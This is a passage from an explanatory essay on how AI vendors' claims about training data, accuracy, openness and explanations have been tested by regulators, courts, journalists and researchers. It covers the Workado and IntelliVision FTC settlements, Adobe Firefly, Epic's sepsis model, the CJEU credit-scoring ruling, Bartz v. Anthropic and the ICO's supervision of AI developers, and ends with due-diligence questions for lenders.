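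Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, supported the case but didn't want it to fix the meaning of "bias". Equal error rates across groups are one definition, but people reasonably dispute whether it is the best one. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that a company that uses such a word without defining it must be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. This is one commissioner's statement, though it draws on FTC policy from 1984. The same standard would suit the word "transparent". A vendor that keeps good records of its training data and advertises "fully traceable decisions" would have to define that phrase or substantiate what a lender would naturally take it to mean.

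*FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the FTC made the settlement final in January 2025. IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect a photo held up to the camera. It must also have competent testing to support any such claim. The FTC's summary of these terms doesn't mention training data, even though the false count of faces was part of the first charge.

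### A detector that students built

The FTC's next case on this subject concerned Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its training data included no blog posts and no output from the other chatbots that Workado named in its advertisements.

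The students had also published their test results. On non-academic text, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado had applied the result for academic text to marketing copy without testing.

The two lower figures describe different failures. If they come from the same test, and half the passages in it were AI-written, the model must have classified roughly 96% of the human-written ones correctly. It would then have missed much of the AI text but seldom mislabeled human writing as AI-written, and false accusations against human writers are the harm the complaint mentions first. The FTC's own announcement obscured this difference by giving 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also hurt different people, so a lender should be just as careful with a single accuracy figure for a credit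 model.

The documentation in this case was good. The students had recorded what they trained the model on and how well it worked, and anyone who traced the product back to its source could have read this. Workado did not pass the information on to its customers, either because it knew less about the model than was on the model's public web page or because it preferred not to share it.

FTC officials announced that the final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The complaint's only charge concerns accuracy. The false account of the training data helps explain why the accuracy claim was wrong, but it isn't charged separately. Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order*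 records that Workado neither admitted nor denied them.

The two cases protect buyers less on data than they first appear to. The FTC checked statements about training data and objected to them, but its orders mostly govern statements about performance. A vendor whose product worked well might get away with misstating where its data came from.

### Licensed pictures of uncertain parentage

When Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023, it said the results were safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on licensed pictures, such as those in its Adobe Stock library, and on public-domain work. This claim set Firefly apart from its rivals, and designers had reason to care because artists and picture agencies were suing other companies for training on images taken from the web.

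In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe's "Ethical" Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated. Contributors had made them with tools that included Midjourney, a rival to Firefly, and uploaded them to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that AI-generated images were a very small part of its library and that every submission is moderated to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

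Adobe's claim could still be true on a narrow reading, because the contributors had agreed to its terms and so had licensed each picture they submitted. But Adobe had no control over the pictures Midjourney was trained on. Its reply about what appears in an image didn't address the complaint, which was about how the image was made. A moderator can check a picture of a lighthouse for trademarks, but can't tell from it whose lighthouse pictures were used to train the generator.

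Provenance records therefore need to go back more than one step wherever a supplier may have used AI. In the loan example, even with a valid contract, the vendor might buy files from a bureau that had filled gaps in its data with incomes estimated by another company's model.

About 95% of Firefly's training images were what customers would have expected, but customers learned about the other 5% from journalists. The Bloomberg report does not suggest that Firefly is as exposed to copyright claims as a generator trained on scraped images, and Adobe's European training summary has since earned a better grade for usefulness than those of the large chatbot companies.

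### Open, except for the data

"Open" has a settled meaning for ordinary software, where anyone with the source code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code. People can run and adapt a model with its weights, the numbers that training produced, but they can't rebuild it from the weights alone.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) surveyed more than 45 text and image models whose makers called them open. They scored each model on 14 aspects, including its training data, code, documentation and licence. Many were "open weight" at best, and companies most often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. The researchers call the practice of presenting such models as open "open-washing", and suspect some companies of seeking the good reputation and lighter regulation that come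 with openness.

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models a legal incentive to use the open-source label. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation they must otherwise give to regulators and to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training content.

The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data themselves, because hospitals and others can't lawfully share theirs. Critics objected that nobody can check such a description without the data. Both sides have a point, since a developer can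 adapt a model without the training data but an author would need them to search for her book.

The one real advantage of an open-weight model over a closed one is that a lender can keep a copy of the exact version it used and rerun a disputed case years later, whatever the vendor does. The lender may still know no more about where the training data came from than it would with a closed model. OLMo shows that a developer can publish the data too, at least if it can choose data it is free to share.

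### A sepsis alarm that missed most of the sepsis

Like "open", "validated" can mean many things. Many American hospitals use Epic's records software, and the company supplied them with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside Epic had published a thorough test of it.

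Wong and colleagues (2021) ran one at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They took 38,455 hospital stays, calculated the model's scores, and compared them with who developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alarm threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
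|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases and raised an alarm for 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of the cases and were the group a warning could have helped most.

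Epic objected that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning that a hospital does before it switches the alarm on. The objection about tuning is partly fair, but moving the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, and with an AUC of 0.63, any threshold would produce many of one or the other. Epic also pointed out that customers could see the model's full formula and inputs. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a points system does, so it was quite transparent by the standards of machine learning. But hospitals could read the weights and still not know that the model would miss most of their patients with sepsis.

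One hospital's results don't show how well a model will work elsewhere, and a poor predictor can still be useful if people respond well to it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to have their Epic sepsis alerts either shown to staff, including a pharmacist, or hidden. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, an effect on care that an AUC doesn't measure.

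In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which tend to mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. With that recommendation, Epic in effect conceded the study's main lesson, whatever it thought of the study's methods. The Michigan figures no longer describe what Epic sells, and each version a hospital trains needs its own test.

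### What a refused customer can demand in Europe

A hospital or lender can decline to buy an AI system, but people affected by its decisions depend on what the law lets them ask. The leading European case on this began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

A phone company refused a contract to an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated check by the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided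 that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had told her nothing new.

CK went to court again. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges in Vienna noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. That information can hardly have led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data used about her, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To check that this information was accurate, she would also need a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

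The Vienna court asked the CJEU, the EU's highest court, how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU answered in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Rudin had complained in 2018 that nobody could tell whether European law required explanations to be faithful. Under the CJEU's wording, an account of principles that the company didn't apply would clearly fail.

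The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The person should be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) presents this as mandatory, but the Court's "could" is weaker and seems to leave companies room to choose another form of explanation.

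A company that considers the information a trade secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

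This seems a sensible way to deal with secrecy, since an official with the formula can check whether the explanation is true even if CK never sees the formula. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls it only a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to the protected details. The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer, which judges in Vienna then had to apply.

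The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a loan officer really does weigh up each case. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A loan applicant may therefore be able to question the company that scored her as well as the lender.

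Article 86 of the AI Act should close part of that gap. It lets a person ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions the deployer makes based on the system's output, including credit scores, even if the system doesn't decide alone. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR. The rules for high-risk credit systems are now due in December 2027, so applicants can't count on using Article 86 before then.

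The lender has to give this explanation even if only the vendor knows how the model works. The lender can probably describe the system's role without help ("our staff refuse anyone below 620"), but the main elements of the decision are harder to explain if the vendor sends only a number.

### American refusal letters

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse-action notice, which must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary advises against giving more than four.

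A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the data. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed machine learning in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone can't lawfully use the model for credit decisions. In 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form when the real one isn't listed. For example, if a model marked an applicant down because of where she shops, the lender can't give "insufficient income" as the reason.

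The Bureau has since changed direction, withdrawing dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. This shift affects how vigorously the rules are enforced more than what they require. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, so it doesn't depend on guidance, and only Congress can repeal it.

| | GDPR | Article 86 | US notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which refusals | Those based solely on automated processing | Those based on a high-risk system's output, from December 2027 | Credit refusals generally |
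| Reasons | How the company actually used her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| What would have changed the result | Perhaps | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Source of her data | Yes, as far as the company knows it | Not mentioned | The name of the bureau, and a free report |

Suppose the refused applicant's file contains another woman's default. An American lender would write that it refused her because of a past default, and name the credit bureau. She would order the report, see a car loan she never had, and dispute it. She could do this even if the lender's staff understood nothing about the model, provided the software had picked out the right reason. It may not have, because different ways of calculating the reasons can give different answers for the same model, as the laboratory tests showed.

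In Europe she could ask which data the lender used, how it used them and where it got them. With the simple points system, a good reply would be that the default took 90 points off her score, that she would have scored 685 without it and that the lender approves applicants who score at least 620. She would learn more from this than from the American letter, but she usually has to know that she can ask.

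The two systems differ more over the £40 phone bill. The default is really hers, and an American lender could correctly give the reason in the same words it would use for a missed mortgage payment. The official commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A European explanation that satisfied the CJEU ought to reveal that the model treats the phone bill and a missed mortgage payment alike, and she could then argue that this is unreasonable. Under either system, she wouldn't learn which decision about the training data made the model behave that way.

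### Facts that took a lawsuit

Authors who wanted to know whether an AI company had used their books had no comparable right to ask, so some of them sued. In August 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other writers brought a case against Anthropic. They could initially point to Books3, a collection of pirated books already widely known to have been used in AI training. During the case, the company had to produce internal records, which revealed much more than Books3.

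Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic acquired books. The company downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021. It took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

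The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

For the novelist, the most useful result of the case may be the settlement website's list of covered books, which authors could search for their own titles. This came close to letting her check whether a dataset includes her book, which none of the transparency laws allows. It also gave information about the source, which no test on the model could have provided. But the list covers only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so a missing title doesn't show that Anthropic never downloaded the book. A listed title shows that Anthropic downloaded the book, though not necessarily that it trained a model on it, since the company used only some of its library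 for training.

To get this far, the case needed three people willing to be named as plaintiffs, lawyers prepared to risk years of work, and a law with damages high enough to make the lawsuit worthwhile. It settled without a trial, so any further records that a trial might have brought out stayed with the company.

### Ten companies and one regulator

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has taken a milder approach. Almond (2024), writing for the ICO in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*, reported that it had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of large models. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, it chose 11 companies based on their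 risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data.

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven companies had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot Grok.

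*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for using personal data, give people meaningful information, let them exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The changes the ICO has given as examples are modest. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain the different purposes for which it processes their data when developing a model. Apple promised to describe its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters in its privacy documents, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

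These are better descriptions of what the companies do, and people who have never used a chatbot now have a policy meant for them, but they still can't learn from it whether their old blogs are in the data. The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers both finished changes and promises, and the ICO is still monitoring whether the companies keep those promises. Bartz's lawyers obtained file counts and download dates, while two years of supervision mostly produced changes in wording. But the ICO reached ten companies without a lawsuit, on behalf of people who could never have afforded one.

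The ICO also admits that current ways of training models make it technically hard to comply with British data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. This suggests that developers may be unable to fully honour some legal rights, such as the right to have personal data erased, once a model has been trained, even if their privacy policies are clear.

### What a lender should ask before it buys

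None of these cases shows how often vendors make false claims. Regulators and journalists look for wrongdoing, and authors sue when they think they have found it. Vendors rarely face complaints if their claims are accurate or if nobody has checked them. The Michigan team had a better reason for its choice, since many hospitals relied on the model, but it is still only one model. These cases don't justify concluding that most vendors mislead their customers, or that the problem is rare because few have been caught.

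The cases show where vendors' claims tend to fail, and a lender choosing a credit model can ask about those points before signing a contract.

| Question for the vendor | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How well does this version work on borrowers like ours? | A test on the lender's own past loans, run by its own staff, with wrong approvals and, where outcomes are known, wrong refusals counted separately for each group |
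| Who built the model? | The name and version of any model from another company, with its original documentation and test results |
| How many different people do the training data cover? | Counts of distinct borrowers by country and year, without copies, variants or synthetic records |
| Who supplied the data, and where did the supplier get them? | Contracts and licences, followed back past the first supplier, and a list of any fields that another model estimated |
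| How do you know that the reasons you give for a refusal are the real ones? | Reruns on files that the lender picks, and the name of the explanation method and its reference values |
| Can you reconstruct a decision from last March? | The full record of a case chosen by the lender, delivered by an agreed deadline |
| What does "open", "transparent" or "unbiased" mean in your brochure? | A written definition in the contract, with a test for it |
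| What will you show a regulator or a court if you consider the model secret? | A written undertaking to hand over what they need to check an explanation |
| What have outside tests found, and what did you change? | The published studies, including bad ones, and results for the current version |

The lender should choose the test files itself, preferably at random, because a vendor that picks its own example will pick one that works.
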